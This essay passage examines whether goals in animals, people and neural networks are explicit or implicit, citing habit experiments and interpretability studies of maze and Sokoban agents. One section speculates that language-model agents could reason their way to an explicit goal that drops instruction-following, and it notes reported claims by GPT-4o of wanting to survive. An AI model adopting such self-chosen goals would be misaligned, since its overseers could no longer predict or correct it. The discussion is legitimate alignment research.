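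The same reversal appears in two goals that are each clearly explicit in some respect. Suppose a woman sincerely resolves to stop looking at her phone in bed. She can explain the resolution to anyone who asks, but she keeps it on only 3 nights out of 30. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) analysed data on action slips, in which people do something other than what they intended, and found that habitual responses become active whatever a person's goals are. The other goal belongs to the planner from the corridor example. Its list of rewards governs every move it makes, and changing two entries sends it to the other end of the corridor, but it can't report its goal because it can only move left and right. The woman's resolution is more reportable than the planner's goal, but the planner's goal has a wider scope and is easier to edit.

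On three of the nights, the woman can say what she is acting on, which the planner never can. One might object that she can't report the goal she acts on, because on the other 27 nights she acts on something else, but that objection holds only for those 27 nights.

We could return to a single scale by scoring each goal on every dimension and adding up the scores, but we would have to decide how much each dimension counts, which depends on what we want to know. An engineer who may need to redirect a system cares about editability, while someone who has to rely on a friend's promise cares more about scope. Without such weights, we can still rank some pairs of goals, though many others have no ranking. One goal is more explicit than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this standard, the planner's goal is more explicit than that of the agent with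 the action table, because it is easier to separate, edit and combine, and the two are equal in scope and reportability.

Rajcic and Søgaard would probably object to this approach. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they warn that existing methods risk treating goals as things inside an agent. They would prefer to simulate many agents and study how goal-directed behaviour emerges as the agents interact with each other and their surroundings. Ants, for instance, can settle on a short path to food by following each other's scent trails, though presumably no ant represents the path as short. The five dimensions can accommodate this case, because finding the shortest path would score low on separability and reportability, as an implicit goal should. But the tests wouldn't explain how the ants find the path, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that looking inside individuals is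 not enough to explain all goal-directed behaviour.

### Whether the dimensions cluster

A more serious objection is that the five dimensions may be independent in principle but go together in practice. With three levels on each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and real systems might occupy only a few of them. Animal traits cluster in this way. Nearly every animal with feathers lays eggs and produces no true milk, so it is useful to divide animals into birds, mammals and so on, even though there are rare exceptions such as the platypus, which has fur and lays eggs. If most goals were either high on nearly all the dimensions or low on nearly all of them, "explicit" and "implicit" would name two natural kinds, with a few exceptions in between.

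There are some reasons to expect this. A goal that is stored separately is usually easier to edit, and a goal that exists only as a set of fixed responses has little that can combine with a new fact. Ngo thinks very intelligent AIs will acquire his six traits more easily. If so, intelligence could make goals more explicit on several of the five dimensions at once. Ngo and colleagues also expect training to increasingly push networks towards internally represented goals, because planning towards goals is often an efficient way to use limited data.

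On the other hand, psychologists have found that a similar set of properties doesn't always occur together. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (Wood, Labrecque and colleagues, 2014) argues that habits have only some of the features of automaticity, although people sometimes use "habitual" and "automatic" interchangeably. A habitual response starts without a goal and needs little conscious monitoring, but people can still largely control it. This is only a parallel, since automaticity isn't the opposite of explicitness, but it is a reason not to assume that properties occur together because one word covers them. Reportability seems especially likely to vary independently of the other properties, because a system needs some means of describing itself to report a goal but can plan very well without that ability.

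To find out, researchers would have to run all five tests on a large and varied sample of systems. The three systems in the table show only that mixed combinations are possible. The sample should include networks trained in many ways, as well as animals and people where the tests allow it. If it contained only lookup tables and purpose-built planners, the results would form two clusters simply because engineers had built two kinds of machine.

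A correlation between the dimensions wouldn't be enough to show that there are two kinds. Height and weight are correlated in adults, but adults don't divide into a tall, heavy kind and a short, light kind with hardly anyone in between. The objection holds only if few systems fall between the two groups. If researchers tested 200 systems and found 95 high on at least four dimensions, 90 low on at least four, and only 15 others, that would be strong evidence of clustering. An even spread between the extremes would count against two kinds, even if the correlation was high.

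Researchers could also try to change one dimension at a time, for example by training a network to report its goal more accurately and then checking whether the goal had become easier to edit. They could also test a network repeatedly during training to see whether all five dimensions rose together. If they usually rose together, and quickly, few systems would spend long between having an implicit goal and having an explicit one. If researchers could easily raise any one dimension without changing the others, any clusters in the sample would probably reflect how people happen to build and train systems.

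## Whether goals pass gradually between deliberate pursuit and habit

A woman who has just moved house has to think about which way to drive home from work. A year later she gets there without thinking, and on the evening of a dental appointment she may drive home by mistake. She used to choose each turning because it served her goal, but now she tends to take those turnings whether or not they do. If no single drive made the difference, there may be no sharp line between deliberate pursuit and habit.

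That conclusion needs more support. Her driving could change smoothly because two separate mechanisms both control it and one slowly takes over. It could also change abruptly one evening, after months of little apparent change. Psychologists have studied such changes in rats and people for more than forty years, so there is some evidence about which happens.

### The devaluation test

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. It may press because it wants the pellet and knows that pressing produces one, or because practice has made pressing its response to the lever. While the rat is hungry, both explanations predict the same behaviour. The devaluation test makes them predict different things:

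1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food unattractive. Either the rat gets some for free and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, or it eats until it has had enough.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.
4. In some experiments the lever then delivers food again, to check that the rat really has gone off it.

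In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, for example, rats got 40 free helpings of the food on each of three days, followed immediately by an injection. The injection contained lithium chloride for one group and only salt water for the other. A day after the last injection, both groups spent ten minutes with a lever that did nothing.

The lever must deliver no food in the third step, because a rat that tasted the food again could learn that pressing now leads to something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats that had learned to dislike the food pressed as often as the others while no food came, but less often once it did.

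According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), devaluing the food should directly reduce a rat's pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food, and can judge the food by its current needs and use that judgement to decide whether to press. Abel and Ho treat this devaluation test as a test of whether a goal combines with new knowledge. It also comes close to testing editability, because the experimenter changes what the rat wants without changing its training.

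### What practice does to rats

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and got another for free. Some rats then became ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others after eating the free food. When the lever no longer delivered food, the first group pressed it less than the second. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Even the first group still pressed somewhat, and Dickinson later recalled speculating that this remaining pressing was habitual. If he was right, the rats' behaviour was already a mixture of deliberate pursuit and habit after fairly short training.

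Adams then compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats with less training, but the rats with more training pressed as much as if the food were still good. A simple interpretation is that enough practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

Later experiments give less consistent results. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less when they had just had plenty of it, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Between the two tests, some rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports three groups of rats in which devaluation by illness had no detectable effect after extended training. The type of reward may also matter. In *Lever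 Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive to devaluation when they worked for sugar solution but not when they worked for grain pellets, although each group had only five rats.

Rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed even when the training was extensive, as de Wit and colleagues point out. Dickinson explains results like this by suggesting that a rat pressing one lever at a high, constant rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it may lose the knowledge that the food depends on pressing. It would then fail the devaluation test because its goal had become disconnected from its action, even if no habit had grown stronger.

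Group averages can also make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose ten rats switch completely from goal-directed behavior to habit, one rat a day for ten days. The group's average sensitivity to devaluation will fall by a tenth of its starting value each day, even though no rat was ever partway between the two.

### Two systems in the brain

Dual-system theories explain the effect of practice as a shift in the balance between two systems. A goal-directed system represents the food and the fact that pressing the lever produces it. A habit system links the sight of the lever directly to pressing, and each reward strengthens the link. Both systems can be active in a rat at the same time.

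The best evidence for this comes from rats with brain damage. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, damaged one of two neighbouring brain areas before training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area ignored devaluation even after short training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic area still responded to devaluation after training long enough to make healthy rats ignore it.

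In another experiment, the same two researchers overtrained rats with intact brains and temporarily switched off the infralimbic area just before the test (*Inactivation of the Infralimbic Prefrontal Cortex Reinstates Goal-Directed Responding in Overtrained Rats*, 2003). The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. This would be very surprising if practice had slowly converted the goal-directed mechanism into the habitual one, because there would have been no goal-directed mechanism left to restore. The overtrained rats apparently still represented the food and its connection with the lever, but their pressing didn't depend on that representation while the infralimbic area was working. On the view that a goal is explicit only when a system both stores and consults it, the food was then no longer an explicit goal of their pressing, even though they still stored it.

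People show signs of a similar division. De Wit and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study of a task in which some rewards lose their value. People with stronger connections between the caudate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did better at the task, while those with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex did worse.

This shows that a rat's intermediate score on a devaluation test needn't come from a mechanism between deliberate pursuit and habit. It doesn't show that there are only two systems, or that each is either fully on or fully off.

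### Attempts to create habits in people

By 2018, only one published experiment had shown that more practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In that study, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), 31 people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate as much as they wanted of one of them. Those who had practiced for one day then pressed less for that snack. A separate group that had practiced for three days kept pressing for it.

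De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce this effect. The last two attempts closely followed the original procedure.

| Task | Participants | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
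| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In the first experiment, the researchers devalued one of the shocks by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. People then cut their responses to the signal for that shock by 74 per cent, and their responses to the other signal by only 2 per cent. In the second, the researchers removed one earpiece, and responses to the signal for that ear fell by 79 per cent. In the third, they told people that some of the coins would now lose them points. People adjusted in all five experiments, but none showed that those with more practice adjusted less. In the last three, the data were about four times as likely if practice had no such effect as if it had one, which statisticians count as moderate evidence.

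The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. They also found that people kept responding somewhat for devalued rewards, especially in the snack experiments. In Amsterdam, the group with more practice agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, but they were just as sensitive to devaluation as the group with less practice. So one aspect of automatic behaviour may increase while the goal keeps its influence, which fits the idea that explicitness has several dimensions.

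Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of practice. But most people hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, even with only a day of training, so the teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They point out that someone who is full of crisps may still press for more to eat later, or out of boredom. In their own version, 107 people worked for money, and devaluation turned one of the rewards into a loss. Three days of practice again had no more effect than one. This time only 36 people fell into the group less sensitive to devaluation, and they tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant than the other 71 did. Some of the apparent habits in the earlier experiments were therefore probably goals that the experimenters had failed to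 remove.

Another test has been no more successful. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it. A habitual response should persist under this procedure too, but the paper reports that the test didn't detect habits in people.

Some attempts to induce habits in people have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game and found that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who therefore had the most training and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half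 the participants in one experiment and about 30 per cent in the next. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also cite experiments in which the same people showed habits when they had to respond very quickly but were goal-directed when they had longer to prepare.

These results are easier to understand if people form habits but can usually overrule them. They also expose a weakness of the devaluation test, which de Wit and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may keep responding for a worthless reward because of a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test's single score can't distinguish the two. In one study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, failures on a similar test were associated with poor knowledge of which response produced which reward. If strong habits were the cause, one would expect failures to be associated with knowledge of which response belonged to which signal,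 but they weren't.

### Choices that are partly planned

Other experiments try to measure both influences at once. *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, in which a person first picks one of two symbols. The first symbol leads to one pair of items, A, 70 per cent of the time and to another pair, B, 30 per cent of the time. The second symbol has the reverse odds. The person then picks an item from the resulting pair and may win money.

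Suppose she picks the first symbol, happens to reach pair B, and wins. If she repeats what was rewarded, which researchers call *model-free* learning, she will pick the first symbol again. If she uses a model of how the task works, she will switch to the second symbol, because it leads to pair B with probability 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the first. Daw and colleagues found signs of both tendencies in people's choices, and a weighted combination of the two described the choices well.

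This is weaker evidence of a mixture than it appears. *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) found that people given better instructions relied almost entirely on a model, so some of the earlier mixture may have come from people who misunderstood the task. It's also doubtful that model-free learning is the same thing as habit. De Wit and colleagues report studies in which people who relied more on a model were more sensitive to devaluation, while their model-free scores were unrelated to sensitivity. In the phone experiment, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour.

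Instead of mixing two processes, people may use a successor representation, which stores the places they expect to visit separately from the rewards there. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested this in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They first taught people two routes, one ending in a larger reward. They then made a change that made the other route better, and let people experience only the later parts of the routes. In one condition the change swapped the two rewards, and in the other it left the rewards in place but made the routes cross over.

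Someone who plans with an up-to-date model should change her preference between the starting points both when the rewards swap and when the routes cross, while someone who only stores how good each starting point is should change it in neither case. Someone who uses a successor representation, which is intermediate between the two, should change it only when the rewards swap, because when the routes cross she still expects each start to lead to its old end. People adjusted better when the rewards swapped, but they also changed their preferences somewhat when the routes crossed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with planning.

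*Adaptive Integration of Habits into Depth-Limited Planning Defines a Habitual-Goal-Directed Spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people plan a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values for everything after that. In its three-stage task, people seemed to plan fewer steps ahead when under time pressure.

The five-cell corridor shows how this produces intermediate behaviour. Suppose an agent learned the value of each cell while the reward was in cell 5, and stores 0.81 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 3 and 1 for cell 4. Someone then moves the reward to cell 1 and updates the agent's list of rewards but not these stored values. The agent uses the list to plan a certain number of moves, called the depth, and adds the discounted stored value of the cell where the plan stops. At a depth of zero, it chooses by its old stored values alone.

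| Planning depth | In cell 2 | In cell 3 | In cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 moves | right | right | right |
| 1 move | left (1 against 0.81) | right (0.9 against 0.729) | left (0.81 against 0) |
| 2 moves | left (1 against 0.81) | left (0.9 against 0.729) | left (0.81 against 0) |

With no planning, the agent always walks to the old goal. With a depth of one, it reaches the new goal from cell 2, but from cell 3 or 4 it walks back and forth between those two cells forever. With a depth of two, it reaches the new goal from all three cells. In cell 4 it goes left for a bad reason, because its best plan is to turn round and come back to a cell that it still overrates. Once it is in cell 3, the reward is within two steps, so it carries on to the new goal.

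We can't sort this agent's decisions into planned ones and habitual ones, because a single decision can involve both planning and habit. At a depth of one, the agent chooses in cell 2 by comparing 1, which comes from the updated list, with 0.81, which comes from an old stored value.

### From reasoning to a rule

Cummins describes a difference between novices and experts that might seem to be another case of gradual change. A novice who wants to start a dead vacuum cleaner remembers that appliances don't start when they are unplugged. She infers that she should find out whether this one is plugged in, and this becomes a subgoal. An expert has a rule to check the plug whenever an appliance doesn't start, so he doesn't have to work anything out. Cummins expects the novice to be slower and the two to make different kinds of mistakes. Given a cordless vacuum cleaner, for instance, the expert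 might look for the plug, while the novice could work out that there was no point.

Since a rule can be either remembered or merely executed, a trainee can come to check the plug in three ways: by inferring from a belief that she should, by recalling a rule, or by just checking it without doing either. Over a few years, the time she takes might fall smoothly from twenty seconds to two, even if her method changed twice. She might also use all three methods in the same week. Cummins doesn't say how a person passes from one stage to the next, so his example shows what the stages are but not whether there is anything between them.

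Engineers can produce a similar change in a machine. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a strong chess engine that searches through future positions, to evaluate the positions and moves in ten million games. They then trained a network to predict those evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the highest-scoring one, without examining the positions that might follow. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. This result doesn't settle whether the network has learned to look ahead internally.

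The network was weaker than its teacher, and it could fail to finish a game it was winning overwhelmingly. In such a position, many moves get nearly the maximum score. The network had learned which moves tend to lead to a win, but it kept no plan from one move to the next, so it could choose among them almost at random.

Suppose an engineer connects this network to a search and reduces the search in stages, from 1,000 positions per move to 500, and eventually to none. The play might get only slightly worse at each stage, but after the last one the program no longer compares possible futures. So there can be a sharp boundary in the mechanism even when the behaviour barely changes. Someone could still say that the boundary was unimportant by then, since a search through two or three positions had so little influence on the play.

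### From habit back to an explicit goal

Habits can come back under the control of goals. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, suggest that an overtrained rat chooses a whole sequence of actions as a single unit, without evaluating the individual steps. They found that when pressing a lever delivered nothing for long enough, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again, meaning that their pressing depended on how much they valued the reward. Presumably the rats had broken up the sequence and started to evaluate its parts.

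Some AI alignment researchers think language-model agents could instead go from implicit to explicit goals by reasoning. Developers train these agents to break a task into subgoals and to ask what each subgoal is for. An agent that is fixing a bug might go on to ask why the user wants it fixed, and then why it does what users ask. No obvious boundary stops it from asking the same kind of question about its highest-level goals. Training has also given the agent tendencies without any precise statement of what they all serve, which leaves the agent to work that out. It might conclude that following instructions was never its real aim. If it could save that conclusion in memory, its later decisions would start from an explicit goal that conflicted with the tendencies people saw in training.

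An agent gains nothing, by the standard of its present goal, from adopting another. But an agent that misunderstands its goal will also fail to achieve it, so it has some reason to examine that goal more closely. Training penalises agents that drift from their task, but only when they drift during training, and an agent that thinks about its goals at length may consider situations very unlike any it met there.

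People can also reason about a tendency without being able to get rid of it. They can understand why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they still get thirsty. Hunger strikers go further and act on an explicit goal that overrides their drive to eat, sometimes until they die. They still feel hungry, so the explicit goal hasn't replaced the drive.

The same could happen in Dennett's chess program. Suppose its designer gives it a list of aims and the ability to review its own games. It finds that it brought its queen out early in 90 games out of 100, and adds "queen out early" to the list. It now has an explicit goal where before it had only a tendency. The new entry adds a second cause of the behaviour without replacing the first. If someone deletes the entry, the program will still bring its queen out early because the old computations are still there. The program could also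 have misread its games and added an aim that its play had never served.

A language-model agent might adopt a new goal abruptly, by adding an entry to a list in its memory. That one sentence could change much of its behaviour, even if the agent took thousands of small reasoning steps to write it. There is little evidence that agents do this. In 2025, users reported long conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, but the model may have been playing a part that the conversation suggested.

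### What a smooth change can show

Whether behaviour changes smoothly depends partly on how two mechanisms compete. Let *g* be the strength of the goal-directed system and *h* the strength of the habit. Suppose the chance that the habit decides what happens is

P(habit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(h − g)))

Here *k* measures how strictly the stronger one wins. Keep *g* at 1 and let practice slowly raise *h*:

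| Habit strength *h* | P(habit) when k = 2 | P(habit) when k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.993 |

The habit grows by the same amount in both columns, and the two mechanisms are equally distinct, but behaviour hardly changes in one column and switches almost completely in the other. So we can't infer from a smooth change that the mechanisms blend into each other, or from an abrupt one that a sharp line separates two kinds of goal.

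The infralimbic experiment is the strongest evidence that practice shifts a mixture of deliberate pursuit and habit, because switching off one part of the brain restored a sensitivity to the outcome's value that seemed to have been lost. The experiments with rushed responses are weaker evidence for this, because a person with a single mechanism that planned as far ahead as time allowed would also fall back on stored values when rushed.

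Depth-limited planning and successor representations are better evidence that the line is not sharp, because they don't depend on slow change. In a single decision, a goal can determine one part of the comparison of options while stored values determine the rest, so there may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether the agent chose by its goal. However, the evidence that people use them comes from a few laboratory tasks, and models that fit people's choices don't establish what their brains are doing.

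Experimenters could distinguish the two readings by switching off the infralimbic area in different groups of rats after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 rewarded presses. If this restored full sensitivity to devaluation in every group, practice would be adding a habit while leaving the goal-directed system unchanged. If it restored less sensitivity in groups with more presses, practice would be changing the goal-directed system.

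## Whether game-playing networks hold goals in an intermediate form

Experimenters can switch off part of a rat's brain, but it is much harder to tell from the brain what the rat is trying to get. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read and overwrite every activation while the network is running. Networks that play simple games are especially convenient to study because researchers can build levels in which different goals would lead to different moves. Training adjusted the weights of the networks described below until they played well. Nobody wrote a goal into them, so any goals they have were learned.

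### An agent that collects too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for opening locked chests in a maze. Keys were scarce in training, so going after them was a good policy, because the agent could use every key it found. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

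In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argues that a network could behave like this without any search, even though the behavior might suggest that the agent had learned to value keys and searched for ways to get them. The network could follow a simple rule: if no key is in sight, move along the wall, and otherwise move towards the key. A feedforward network, which passes each input through its layers once, could carry out this rule.

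Barnett was reasoning about what such a network could do, without examining one. A well-chosen maze could test his suggestion. Suppose the agent can see a key two squares away, across a gap that takes twenty steps to get around, while another key is five steps away behind a corner. An agent that follows the rule will head for the visible key, while one that knows the whole maze and plans the shortest route to a key will go around the corner.

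Even if Barnett is right that there is no search, the goal could still be partly explicit. One network might have a general ability to move towards whatever a certain group of activations marks, which might be keys. Changing those activations to mark coins would make the network collect coins instead. In another network, the response to keys might involve nearly all the weights, so that only retraining could redirect it. Neither network searches, but the first has a much more separable and editable goal, though watching them pick up keys wouldn't reveal this difference.

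A commenter on Barnett's post feared that readers of Hubinger and colleagues would worry only about systems with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. The commenter wanted them to worry about any system that we can sensibly describe as pursuing the wrong goal, whatever its mechanism. The key collector seems to be such a system whether or not it has those explicit components.

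### A maze network with a movable target

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere. The network has 3.5 million parameters and sees only a picture of the maze.

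The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict, with 82.4 per cent accuracy, whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the square where the routes diverged, which helped predict the outcome even after they allowed for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest route to the cheese would be affected only by the number of steps. In this respect, the network resembles Barnett's imagined agent, which heads for the key it can see.

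About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that correspond roughly to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven that tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the network mainly through the position of the cheese, though they must carry something else as well.

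The researchers then tried editing a single activation out of the 32,768. When they set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't always work, and it worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares from which they had removed the cheese, the average probability of each step on the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647. Editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. If every step of a ten-step route had these probabilities, the network would follow the whole route with probability

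0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013 after the single edit, and

0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026 after all eleven.

Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found.

These edits may not have changed the network's goal. Channel 55 seems to record where the cheese is, which is a fact about the maze. Editing it may be like holding an ice cube against a thermostat, which turns the heating on without changing the target temperature. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues measured how the presence of cheese changed the activations, then subtracted that difference. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved just as it would with no cheese in view. However, the only thing to do with cheese in this game is to go to it, and a record of the cheese's position that only serves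 to attract the network is hard to distinguish from a target.

Whichever reading is right, the edit redirected the network only some of the time. Other parts of the network may also have tracked the cheese, which would make the goal hard to edit. Or the network may not have gone to real cheese in that place either, which would mean only that the goal governs a limited share of its behaviour. Comparing the edit with moving the real cheese helps separate these explanations, and the edit does somewhat worse. The goal of reaching the cheese is therefore partly editable. It is also partly separable, because the network tracks the cheese in several places and at least some of the channels carry other information.

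It seems reasonable to call such a goal explicit in the choices that the edit controls, because there the network evidently uses a stored position. Whether the goal is explicit in the other choices remains open. The network's tendency to go to the corner looks less explicit. Mini and colleagues could strengthen it by adding a suitable pattern to the activations, but subtracting the same pattern didn't weaken it, and they identified circuits only for the cheese. One small network can apparently have two goals that are explicit to different degrees.

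### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained a network to play without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. They argued that it had nevertheless learned to plan, because it learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes and did better when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

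In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of this network, with 1.29 million parameters. It got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for each step. They confirmed that six extra rounds of computation at the start raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points.

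Near the start of a level, the network also often walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared when the researchers gave it six extra rounds of computation. The circles therefore seem to be a way of gaining time. But a probe did poorly at detecting when the network was walking in a circle, which suggests that the network doesn't represent that it is doing so. Gaining time is probably an implicit goal, much like getting the queen out early in Dennett's chess program.

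The plans are much easier to find. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which way the network would push a box from each square. It predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction, the network pushed the box in that direction about half the time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe similar plans, which they found independently and changed in 200 simple handmade levels.

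Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that reading these plans doesn't require a probe. They studied the network from 2024 and found individual channels for each direction. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding parts of the plan. When they kept erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 channels chosen at random from the 59.

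The two studies also measured how often an edit could make the network take some alternative to its intended move:

| What the researchers edited | Share of edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Direction of a box, in the channels (2025) | 86.3% |
| Direction of a box, with the probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player, in the channels (2025) | 53.2% |
| Direction of the player, with a probe (2024) | 20.7% |
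| Which box to push next, with a probe (2024) | 15.1% |
| Which target to fill next, with a probe (2024) | 13.2% |

The box probe scores 82.5 per cent, compared with about half before, because in this test an edit counted as a success if any possible alternative worked.

The 2025 study also explains how the network builds its plans. It starts short paths at the boxes and the targets. *Kernels*, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, then extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random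 starting weights.

### The goal that the plan serves

A plan is different from the goal it serves, and changing the plan can leave the goal intact. For example, a driver's list of turns can show where she will go but not what she wants there. If someone changes one of the turns, she will go the wrong way, but when she notices, she will probably look for another route to the place she was trying to reach.

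The Sokoban network behaves similarly. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that if they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. Their edits also tended to fail when the edited plan would have pushed a box into a position from which it could never reach a target. These failures may mean only that activations elsewhere in the network contradicted the edit. But together the observations suggest that the network's goal survived the changes to its plan, and the ease of editing the plan is no evidence that the goal is just as easy to edit.

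There is some evidence about where the goal might be. Eight channels mainly mark the positions of targets and sometimes those of boxes or the player. These marks alone don't make the network fill the targets. Targets matter because certain kernels start paths from them. In Cummins's terms, the network seems to represent where the targets are but only to execute the instruction to push boxes there. To edit the goal, an engineer would probably have to alter those kernels, or make an ordinary floor square register as a target and see whether the network pushed a box onto it and left it there. Attempts to change which target the network would fill next rarely worked, and they are a weaker test because the network would still have been filling targets.

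One of the network's preferences is almost certainly implicit. Each step loses 0.1 points, so training favours short paths, and the network usually takes them. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the plan don't reflect the length of the path. The kernels extend every path at about the same speed, so a short one usually connects first, and the network takes it. To check this, the researchers set up a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network off with both almost complete. With two squares missing from each, it chose the long path. With three missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short path. The network's behaviour in ordinary levels alone would suggest that it wanted to take fewer steps.

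A rare failure raises further doubt about what the network's goal is. In one level, the network pushed a box onto a target, removed it, pushed another box onto the same target, and continued like this indefinitely. A system trying to finish the level should have left the first box in place and pushed the second to another target. The network may have been pursuing a more local goal, such as getting the nearest box onto a target, which normally leads to a finished level. But a planner that aims to finish the level can also get stuck, so this failure doesn't establish which goal the network had.

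### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They saw its plans change but found no sign that it compared the values of competing plans. In the 2025 paper, a team with several of the same members called the same trained network a mesa-optimizer and presented it as an answer to whether such systems exist.

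The later team, which had found the competition between paths, argues that the activations in the path channels work rather like a value function, which estimates how good each move is. Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, these numbers spread along the paths, and the path with the higher numbers tends to win. The network therefore generates alternatives and selects among them.

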